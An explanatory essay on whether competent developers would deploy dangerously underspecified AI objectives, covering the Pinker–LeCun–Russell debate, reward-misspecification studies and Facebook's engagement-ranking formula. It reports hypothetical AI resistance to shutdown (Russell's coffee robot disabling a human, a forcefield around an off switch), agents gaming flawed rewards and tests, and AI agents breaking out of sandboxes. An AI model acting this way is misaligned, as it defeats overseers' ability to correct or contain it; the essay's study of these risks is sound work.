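# Would a competent developer deploy a dangerously underspecified objective? The claim and the deployment record

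## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is whatever developers build, train or tell a system to maximise or achieve, such as winning games, getting clicks on advertisements or labelling photographs correctly. Researchers have long debated whether a very powerful AI could do great harm by pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about. Some prominent sceptics think this danger is largely imaginary because anyone skilled enough to build such an AI would have too much sense to give it such an objective. The best known are Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. Their main opponent on this point has been Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and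 co-author of the field's standard textbook.

A navigation app shows how an objective can leave something out. Drivers want a journey that is quick, safe and not too tiring. The app's developers cannot measure all of that, so they have the app minimise predicted travel time. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. Suppose an accident blocks the main road one morning, and the fastest route is now a narrow street past a primary school. The app sends several hundred cars that way. Each driver saves a few minutes, so the app has done well by its objective, but the children and the street's residents, who were not using the app, are worse off. A more capable app with the same objective would also send cars down the street, and would probably find that route sooner. Such an objective is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something its makers or other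 people care about, so the system can do well by it and still do harm.

### What Pinker and LeCun argue

Pinker presented the argument to a general audience in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science ran an adapted extract as *We're told to fear robots*. He discusses several thought experiments from the literature on AI risk. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach, including human bodies, into paperclips. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. They also require a machine that is clever enough to rewire brains but too dim to grasp what its makers meant.

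The part of the claim about the machine is weaker than the part about the designers. Pinker argues that intelligence consists of balancing conflicting goals, so an intelligent system could not pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. But earlier in the same extract he insists that intelligence and motivation are separate. If that is right, a system could understand that residents dislike traffic and still give their dislike no weight, because nobody put it in the objective. The part about the designers is harder to dismiss, and it has to be tested against evidence because it concerns what people and organisations do.

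Pinker writes that AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it step by step, design it to satisfy many conditions, test it before use and keep adjusting it. Others have since developed this view under the name "AI as normal technology". Pinker made the point more sharply in a reply to a critic, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which appeared on a biologist's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, just as nobody builds any complex technology for one goal and ignores all other consequences: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." He accused Russell of a "two-step" of imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it must have safeguards.

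LeCun reached much the same conclusion from inside the industry. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece arguing that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and a reader preserved the long argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent and super-powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" not to include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but gives no reason to think anyone will leave out the brakes.

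LeCun expected designers to make some mistakes, as they did with early jetliners that lost wings and early cars that had no seat belts. But he pointed out that people have been correcting bad objectives for millennia, in children through upbringing and in adults and corporations through law. He thought machines' objectives should be easier to correct, because engineers can rewrite them directly, whereas laws can only influence people from outside. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second AI solely to neutralise it.

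In the strongest version of the argument, developers can make mistakes, but those who build a dangerous system will know that it is dangerous. They will write in the safeguards they can think of, test for the ones they missed, and keep the means to change the objective afterwards. A disaster therefore requires all of these to fail at once, in an organisation competent enough to build the system.

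Two others in the thread held milder versions. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, thought it would be odd to give a robot the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to kill without also giving it priorities that rank human life above coffee. But she described value alignment, the work of making a system's objectives match human values, as "not easy" and still a research challenge. Zador agreed that the problem was important and unsolved. He added that new technologies often have profound unintended effects, and gave social media's disruption of politics as an example that had surprised him. He objected to the talk of killer robots, which he thought distracted from more serious issues. Finding that a capable company had deployed a bad objective would be compatible with both of these positions, but harder to reconcile with the claim that "nobody would be so stupid".

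### Russell's reply

In his first contribution to the thread, Russell gave a mathematical example of a robot whose only reward (the numerical score it acts to increase) comes from delivering coffee. A nearby human will switch the robot off before it delivers with probability p, unless the robot presses a button that disables the human. If a delivery gives a reward of 1 and pressing the button doesn't reduce it, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any p above zero. This result follows from the objective and doesn't require the robot to have hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

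LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He said that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behaviour, and in the example he is right, because a penalty larger than p for disabling the human would make the robot leave the human alone. Zador objected that a real robot would have to fear retaliation, and that a robot too powerful to fear it would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell was not reassured, since a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things he hopes to prevent. They still disagree about whether developers will think of all the penalties they need, including those for actions that no one has yet imagined.

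That was also the centre of Russell's debate with Pinker the following year, in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Pinker repeated that real artefacts have many goals. Car designers want speed, he said, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". He argued that once designers have settled how much of one goal to give up for another, any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and the system acts to bring about the highest-ranked future it can reach. A navigation app that weighs time, fuel and tolls still has a single ranking, and that ranking still leaves out the school.

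Russell thinks a longer list does not solve the problem either. An objective with a thousand terms will probably lack a million others that never occurred to anyone. His example is the colour of the sky, which is on no list of human values because nobody is proposing to turn it orange with pink stripes, though many people would be upset if somebody did. A powerful optimiser will tend to push such unlisted things to extremes wherever that yields a little more of what is on the list. Russell said that this follows under fairly general algebraic conditions.

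Pinker had two good answers. The first was that the frightening stories all feature a system with one crude goal, and he doubted that AI researchers needed a warning against building one. The second was that no system carries zero risk, so the mere possibility of an omission proves little. Neither fully answers the point about the ranking, which concerns what sensible people forget even after listing everything they can think of. Pinker therefore came to rely on testing, and said engineers ought to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic problems and still missed a flaw in its circuitry. Testing a powerful AI is even harder, because the testers must foresee what the system does to the world as well as what it computes.

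Russell and Pinker were closer than their tone suggests. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker said he favoured anticipating failures. They differed over the reasons for hope. Pinker trusted the normal habits of engineers, while Russell thought the normal way of building AI, with a fixed objective that the designers write down in advance, was itself the problem.

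### The exchange about Facebook

In the 2019 thread, LeCun cited Facebook as evidence that a competent company changes an objective when problems surface. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He added that it had taken measures against clickbait and begun to favour content shared by friends over content from publishers.

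Russell answered that the example "makes my point for me", because Facebook had dropped clickthroughs for being the wrong objective. He wrote that the platform was not especially clever but was "super-powerful" because it held the attention of billions of people every day, and that Facebook had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. He suggested that he and Russell might agree on this, but that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

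Russell had a real case of a leading company deploying, at enormous scale, an objective that it later abandoned. But he had widened the claim he was arguing against. LeCun had called it stupid to omit *safeguards* from a *super-intelligent* machine, while Russell's paraphrase had him calling it stupid to put the wrong objective into a super-powerful one. On the podcast, Russell moved further from the thread by having LeCun say outright that clickthrough was "the incorrect objective", words that LeCun does not use in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. The Facebook story does not directly refute LeCun's narrower claim, because the news feed was not superintelligent. It does show that talented engineers at a rich company can choose badly. Russell and LeCun did not settle whether such engineers would choose better with more at stake.

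It also left open how well the repair worked. LeCun counted the changes as a success because they happened. Russell replied that the platform was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that was maximising profit. Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, added that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

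### The argument in 2026

Neither sceptic has withdrawn the argument. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, Pinker (2026) still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine, though the letter's subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) referred back to his 2018 scepticism and distinguished AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom.

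The case against Pinker has meanwhile grown stronger on a related question, whether AI will become much more capable. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reviewed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that it would, and compared them with the progress that followed. This undercuts the reassurance that very powerful AI is too remote to worry about, but it has no direct bearing on how careful the people building it are.

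LeCun has restated his view more bluntly and with a different emphasis. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun calling this and similar incidents "totally preventable" and saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Eleven days later, at an event in Seoul, he said that with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, according to Park Ji-eun's (2026) Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*.

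In 2019 LeCun argued that people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would not be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. By 2026 he was describing some of the most capable developers as careless about containing their own systems. The two statements are compatible, since he does not regard today's agents as superintelligent. But calling harm "preventable" is much less reassuring than saying that nobody would build a system that causes it. A system that causes harm by doing exactly what its makers asked is also close to the definition of one with an underspecified objective, although LeCun blamed the containment in this case.

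Others have become more optimistic for different reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) disputes the optimism but reports two examples of it. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. These are judgements about how well present methods work, and they do not depend on the idea that a competent developer would never omit anything important.

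### Four claims in one

"Nobody would be that careless" runs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification claim | Competent developers would not leave anything important out of a powerful system's objective. | A capable organisation deploys an objective with an important omission. |
| Testing claim | Tests before release would expose a dangerous omission. | The omission gets through the tests. |
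| Correction claim | Developers would notice and repair an omission that slipped through before it did grave harm. | Grave harm comes before the repair, or the repair never comes. |
| Stakes claim | Developers grow more careful as the possible harm grows, so past lapses say little about very powerful AI. | Carelessness persists where developers know that the possible harm is large. |

The first three work as successive barriers. The probability of grave harm is roughly the probability of an omission, times the probability that tests miss it, times the probability that nobody repairs it in time. If each barrier failed independently one time in ten, disaster would follow one time in a thousand. Bengio suggested in the Facebook thread that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell would not be, because humanity is at stake.

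But the failures may well have a common cause. A company in a hurry may choose a crude objective, cut testing short and put off an expensive repair. The barriers then tend to fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail. Managers may also release a system even after tests expose an omission, so the testing claim could be true without preventing a dangerous deployment.

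Sceptics answer all evidence from the past with the stakes claim. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes LeCun's shortest version of it, from a public debate with Bengio: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." If he is right, a long list of badly chosen objectives in social media or advertising would not change the conclusion about very powerful AI.

### What to ask of each case

A case bears on these claims only if it involves a developer who was competent by some measure other than the outcome. If the outcome is the measure, a sceptic can answer every failure by saying that the developer was evidently not competent, and the claim becomes true by definition. Fairer measures are the developer's staff, money, technical record and standing in the industry before the failure.

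The next question is what the objective left out, and whether anyone in the organisation knew. An omission that no one foresaw supports Russell's view that the list is never complete. If employees had pointed out the omission and managers accepted it, the case suggests that knowing about a gap is not enough to close it, a point neither Russell nor Pinker dwelt on in 2020. It also matters whether a better objective was available at the time. If every alternative was worse, or if nobody could measure what mattered, the developer's choice may have been reasonable rather than careless, despite its bad side effect.

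The remaining questions are how bad the harm was, how long correction took, and who forced it. If a company finds the fault in its own data and fixes it within a week, that is good evidence for the correction claim. A fix that comes after several years, a leaked document and a lawsuit is much less reassuring, because it depended on outsiders who had the time and means to object.

Harms caused by software bugs, where a program departs from what its makers intended, do not belong in the record. If the navigation app sends a driver to a bridge that closed years ago because someone entered the map data wrongly, correcting the entry removes the harm without changing the objective. In the school street case, the cars will still come even if every line of code works as intended. The Pentium flaw was a bug, since Intel wanted correct arithmetic and the chip made errors. Facebook's clickthrough objective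 was not a bug, because the system did produce clicks. In many real accidents, a coding error starts the damage and an objective with no limit on losses lets it continue.

The claim that "no competent developer would deploy an objective with a dangerous omission" is universal, so one clear counterexample makes it false. A collection of notorious failures cannot show how often competent developers deploy such objectives, because the cases are not a random sample. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many systems organisations deployed in all, including the thousands of spam filters, warehouse schedulers and thermostats whose objectives have caused no trouble. Notorious cases overrepresent failures, but the record also misses some harms because they are diffuse or fall on people who cannot trace them to an algorithm.

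## Can experts tell when an objective leaves something out?

Pinker and LeCun both assume that skilled people can recognise a bad objective, either when they write it or when they watch a system pursue it. Researchers can check this most directly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The developer has to write the reward as an explicit formula, so other people can compare what the formula rewards with what the developer wanted.

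### Why a harmful omission can look like progress

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that changes the world on the human's behalf. The human's utility, a number for how good the state of the world is, rises whenever any attribute rises. But the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are in full use, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The human describes some of the attributes to the robot and leaves out at least one. The robot then raises a proxy that depends only on the described attributes until it can go no higher.

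Imagine a workshop with ten hours of staff time a day. Its owner cares about the hours staff spend on production, *a*, and on maintaining the machines, *b*. Both have diminishing returns, so the first hour of maintenance matters much more than the fifth. The value of a day is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The owner tells a scheduling program to maximise *a*. At the start, staff spend three hours on each task and are idle for four. Suppose the program first assigns the idle hours to production, since that is the easiest change.

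| Stage | Production, *a* (rewarded) | Maintenance, *b* (omitted) | Value, ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 2.20 |
| Idle hours used up | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| Maintenance cut | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Maintenance nearly gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Filling the idle hours brings the day's value close to its maximum of 3.22, which is reached at five hours each of production and maintenance. After that, the program can raise production only by cutting maintenance. At nine hours of production and one of maintenance, production has tripled, but the day's value is back where it started. It then falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero.

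A trial that ends while staff still have idle time will pass, and it should, because the program has made the workshop better. Even an owner who remembered to check maintenance during the trial would find it unchanged at three hours. The harm begins once staff have no idle time left, when the reward keeps rising but the value falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can happen with any incomplete proxy, however well chosen. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at the lowest level it can reach. Whether that is a disaster depends on two conditions. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.) The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to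 matter. When both hold, optimising a fixed proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever method the robot uses.

When the theorem's conditions fail, an omission need not be dangerous. If a law required two hours of maintenance a day, the program would stop at eight hours of production and two of maintenance, where the value is 2.77, still better than at the start. If the value were *a* + *b*, moving an hour from maintenance to production would not change it. But where the conditions hold, picking better items for the list does not remove the danger, which supports Russell's point that a longer list of goals still leaves gaps. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the designer rewards, total value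 ends up lower than it began.

They propose two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, in which case the scheduling program would stop at seven hours of production and three of maintenance. This means protecting things that nobody has listed, which they accept is hard. Alternatively, the human could regularly revise the proxy to reward whatever currently matters most. At seven hours and three, another hour of maintenance is worth more than another hour of production, so the owner would start rewarding *b* and would stop the program at five hours each. Revising the proxy works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the human's reactions, and leaves the human able to change the proxy. The owner must also have thought of maintenance by then. LeCun's plan of rewriting objectives when problems appear depends on much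 the same conditions.

The workshop illustrates Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is too strong if taken literally. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) both treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and analyse what happens as a system pushes the proxy higher. The proxy stays useful if extreme scores come mostly from extreme success, but if they come mostly from extreme errors, further optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst cases, harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that a proxy can rank some worse behaviour above a better one without the outcome being bad, let alone catastrophic. A developer therefore needs to know how the proxy behaves at the extremes, where a short test provides very little data.

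### Stronger agents and the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in trained agents. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations and paired each with a "true" reward that they didn't use in training. They trained agents of varying capability, mainly by making the neural network between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, and scored every agent on both rewards.

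In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One of these agents controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. With a small network, the car merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind it, but with a large one it stopped on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck. A developer who tested only the small networks would not have seen this failure.

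The usual statistical check, whether the flawed and true rewards are correlated, would not have given much warning either. In most cases they were positively correlated, often strongly, and the true reward still fell. The exception was the speed reward in the merging example, where the correlation was negative. In Riverraid, where one flawed reward put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training at first improved both scores and then lowered the true one, much as in the workshop. Pan and colleagues also built software to flag harmful agents by comparing them with a trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

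These results need some discounting, because the researchers planted the flaws on purpose and four of the nine did no harm as the networks grew. A fifth is debatable, since in the insulin simulation the "flawed" reward was the patient's health risk and the "true" one was the cost of treatment to a patient short of money. The agents were also small by today's standards and could not read instructions. *SpecBench* (2026) found that among language models that write code, stronger models exploit their tests less than weaker ones, though all do so to some extent.

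### The rewards that experts write

Pan and colleagues knew where the flaws were, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that were not meant to have any. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and applied eight simple checks. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten described its set-up fully.

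One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. A second check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which they say nobody should hold to real-world standards.)

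A competent designer may include a safeguard term, as LeCun expected, but it is easy to make that term far too small. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy reward that gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Although the crash penalty looks severe, a car that crashes on one trip in six averages zero, the same as a parked car, so the reward favours driving for any car that crashes less often than that. For the reward to favour driving only when a car crashes on fewer than one in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million.

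Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits instead of results, usually to speed up learning. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has since proved, for a simple model, that even a small reward for a means can stop a system from pursuing its goal, if collecting that reward repeatedly yields more on average than reaching the goal.

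Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the numbers until the agent behaved acceptably. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and judged some of the checks impractical for anything as complex as driving.

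Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people go through this process. The participants, most of them doctoral students, came from four American research universities and had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world, with a cash bonus for the ten best results. The agent's goal was to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, it became thirsty at random, and it could drink only at the water. Participants had to choose just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise was a correct answer available from the start.

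Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Most participants had ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned each a matching number, forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, treating it as a middling state. With that reward function, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. Another participant said aloud that a positive reward for that state was "not the way to go", but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it and failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

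An hour in a toy world is a poor model of an engineering team with a year and a budget, and doctoral students are not the most experienced people in the field. But the task was very simple, and Booth and colleagues had told the participants exactly what counted as success, which developers of real products rarely know. Practitioners use trial and error too. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it to design their most recent reward.

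Later studies have tested whether better tools help. In the same grid world, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards and asked which better matched an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. Unaided, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. They were then shown an alignment score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a reward's ranking of the runs matches the expert's. With the score, they chose correctly 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a chart.

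Writing a reward proved harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on rewards from unaided participants landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for agents trained on rewards from participants who saw the alignment score. The size of this gap is very uncertain because one group had five people and the other had six. Even the aided group needed 44 adjustments on average.

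Language models can now do much of the work of designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises it based on the results. These rewards usually lead to higher benchmark scores than human-written ones. But people wrote the objectives that the benchmarks score, and those can leave things out too. A simulated humanoid could earn a high score for walking by hopping backwards. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

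Two of the researchers also rated videos of the agents. Their judgements of whether the agent had completed the task agreed well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly on the care tasks (0.36). They suggest this is because success on the care tasks depends on things like contact force, which a video does not show. This is a very small study, with only two raters, but it illustrates a general problem for the testing claim, because people who test a system by watching it will miss failures that aren't visible.

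### Are these only drafts?

A sceptic can fairly object that these rewards are drafts that researchers wrote to finish a paper or an exercise, and that nobody would deploy them. Knox and colleagues say they do not seek to condemn the work they reviewed. They also discuss keeping the crash penalty light early in training, because a heavy one may teach a poor driver never to move. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that when agents have exploited flawed rewards, the results have typically been harmless.

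Developers can even build a system that treats its written reward as provisional. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, written with particular situations in mind, and should act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered. Standard reinforcement learning instead optimizes the reward as written.

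The objection also assumes that some step between the draft and the product will expose the flaws. More trial and error will remove the failures that turn up in testing, which is probably why Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. It will not remove failures that appear only outside the tests, such as those in the harder layout of the grid world. Testing the situations that look hardest can also miss flaws. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the self-driving car crashed in one scene that exposed a flaw, a nearly empty road with two other cars on it.

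The sceptics' best evidence is that simple tools helped so much. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic, and people who were mediocre at judging rewards became good at it when they had an alignment score. Many flaws are evidently easy to find once someone compares the reward with explicit human judgements about outcomes. A team that did this routinely would make far fewer mistakes than the participants in these studies.

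However, the comparison can cover only outcomes the judges have been shown. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if the sample runs come from only some situations, the score may miss flaws in others. Suppose the workshop's owner ranked sample days from the period when staff still had idle time. Each day would include three hours of maintenance, so the owner would rank the days by production alone. Ranking them by the program's reward would give the same order, and its alignment score would be a perfect 1.

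## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by engagement?

Facebook's News Feed is the list of posts people see when they open the site, and software decides their order. In early 2018 the company began ordering posts by a new measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how this objective came about because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to American financial regulators and Congress in 2021. News organisations obtained copies, and the collection became known as the Facebook Papers.

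Facebook designed MSI at about the time when, by LeCun's account to Russell, it stopped using time spent as a criterion. It intended MSI as an improvement, but MSI also had a serious omission.

### How Facebook chose the formula

Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it closely watches engagement, meaning the things users do that a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. During 2017 users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and they wrote fewer original posts, as they had for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The teams that studied the decline never fully explained it, but they suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts from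 ordinary people.

Facebook publicly said the change was for users' well-being. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, promised in *Bringing People Closer Together* to favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice, over videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. An employee pointed out in an internal training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them", so the public and private motives were compatible.

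The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, describes this work, drawing on an internal note dated 21 December 2017. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many placed little value on having a post reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the resharer and that person's friends.

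The team also used experiments in which some people received a few more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The weights therefore came partly from what people called meaningful and partly from what kept them posting. Despite the survey answers about reshares, a plain reshare ended up worth five likes, and a reshare with a few words added could be worth thirty.

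In the version that Metz describes, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To count as significant it needed at least five tokens (units of text, roughly words), though a photo or video was enough for shares and messages. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for events: 5 for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.)

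Suppose a woman posts to tell her friends that she is home after an operation, while a political page posts an insult about people who live on state benefits, and strangers argue about it in the comments. Suppose also that the ranking counts interactions between friends in full.

| | Points each | Home from hospital | Insult to people on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes: 60 | 40 likes: 40 |
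| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 "love": 50 | 80 "angry": 400 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none: 0 | 20 reshares: 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 6 comments: 180 | 50 comments: 1,500 |
| Total | | 290 | 2,040 |
| Multiplier for closeness | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | **290** | **612** |

The multiplier does what its designers wanted, since it removes 70% of the points that strangers generate, but the insult still scores more than twice as much as the news from the hospital. Most of the insult's points come from comments, which earn 30 each whether they are kind or vicious. Even if Facebook gave the "angry" reaction no points, the insult would score 492.

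This arithmetic simplifies the real feed. Facebook predicted how each user would respond to each post, and its software could use more than 10,000 signals. But a formula that scores quarrels and other conversations the same way will favour quarrels wherever they run longer, unless something else in the system offsets this.

### What the tests could not have found

A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook ran three tests before launch, applying the formula at different strengths to a subset of users. She described this as standard practice and said that significant internal and external research had led to MSI. In such trials, called A/B tests, a company gives randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought the change needed thousands of different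 tests because it amounted to rewiring the whole network. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research group, also noticed that the December note did not mention asking users about the words, pictures or videos in posts.

More A/B tests might still have missed the main problem. A newspaper or political party gains little by writing for a new formula while it governs a small share of feeds, but doing so becomes worthwhile once the formula governs nearly all of them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a feedback loop in which people who want attention repeat whatever the algorithm rewards, which gives the algorithm more of it to promote. Engineers have little control over where such a loop ends up. A trial on Facebook could be misleading because publishers had not yet reacted to the formula, just as the workshop trial was misleading because staff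 still had idle hours.

After launch, the numbers Facebook had wanted to raise mostly improved. In tests from August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note that listed time spent viewing the News Feed among the gains, along with revenue. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt their feeds had got worse.

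### What employees noticed

Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, before it adopted MSI. A staff member wrote that favouring "controversial" posts could inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). A colleague replied, "It's possible." Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a similar exchange in which a staff member asked, as devil's advocate, whether the weighting would raise the ratio of controversial posts to agreeable ones.

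Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Post's headline for suggesting that Facebook set out to promote anger. It argues that Facebook gave the extra weight to all five new emoji, including "love" and "haha", and did not intend the consequences. The objection is fair, and it makes the episode a clearer example of an underspecified objective. Facebook wanted a sign that a post had moved people, but did not distinguish between positive and negative reactions. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would have led Facebook to show them more of the same.

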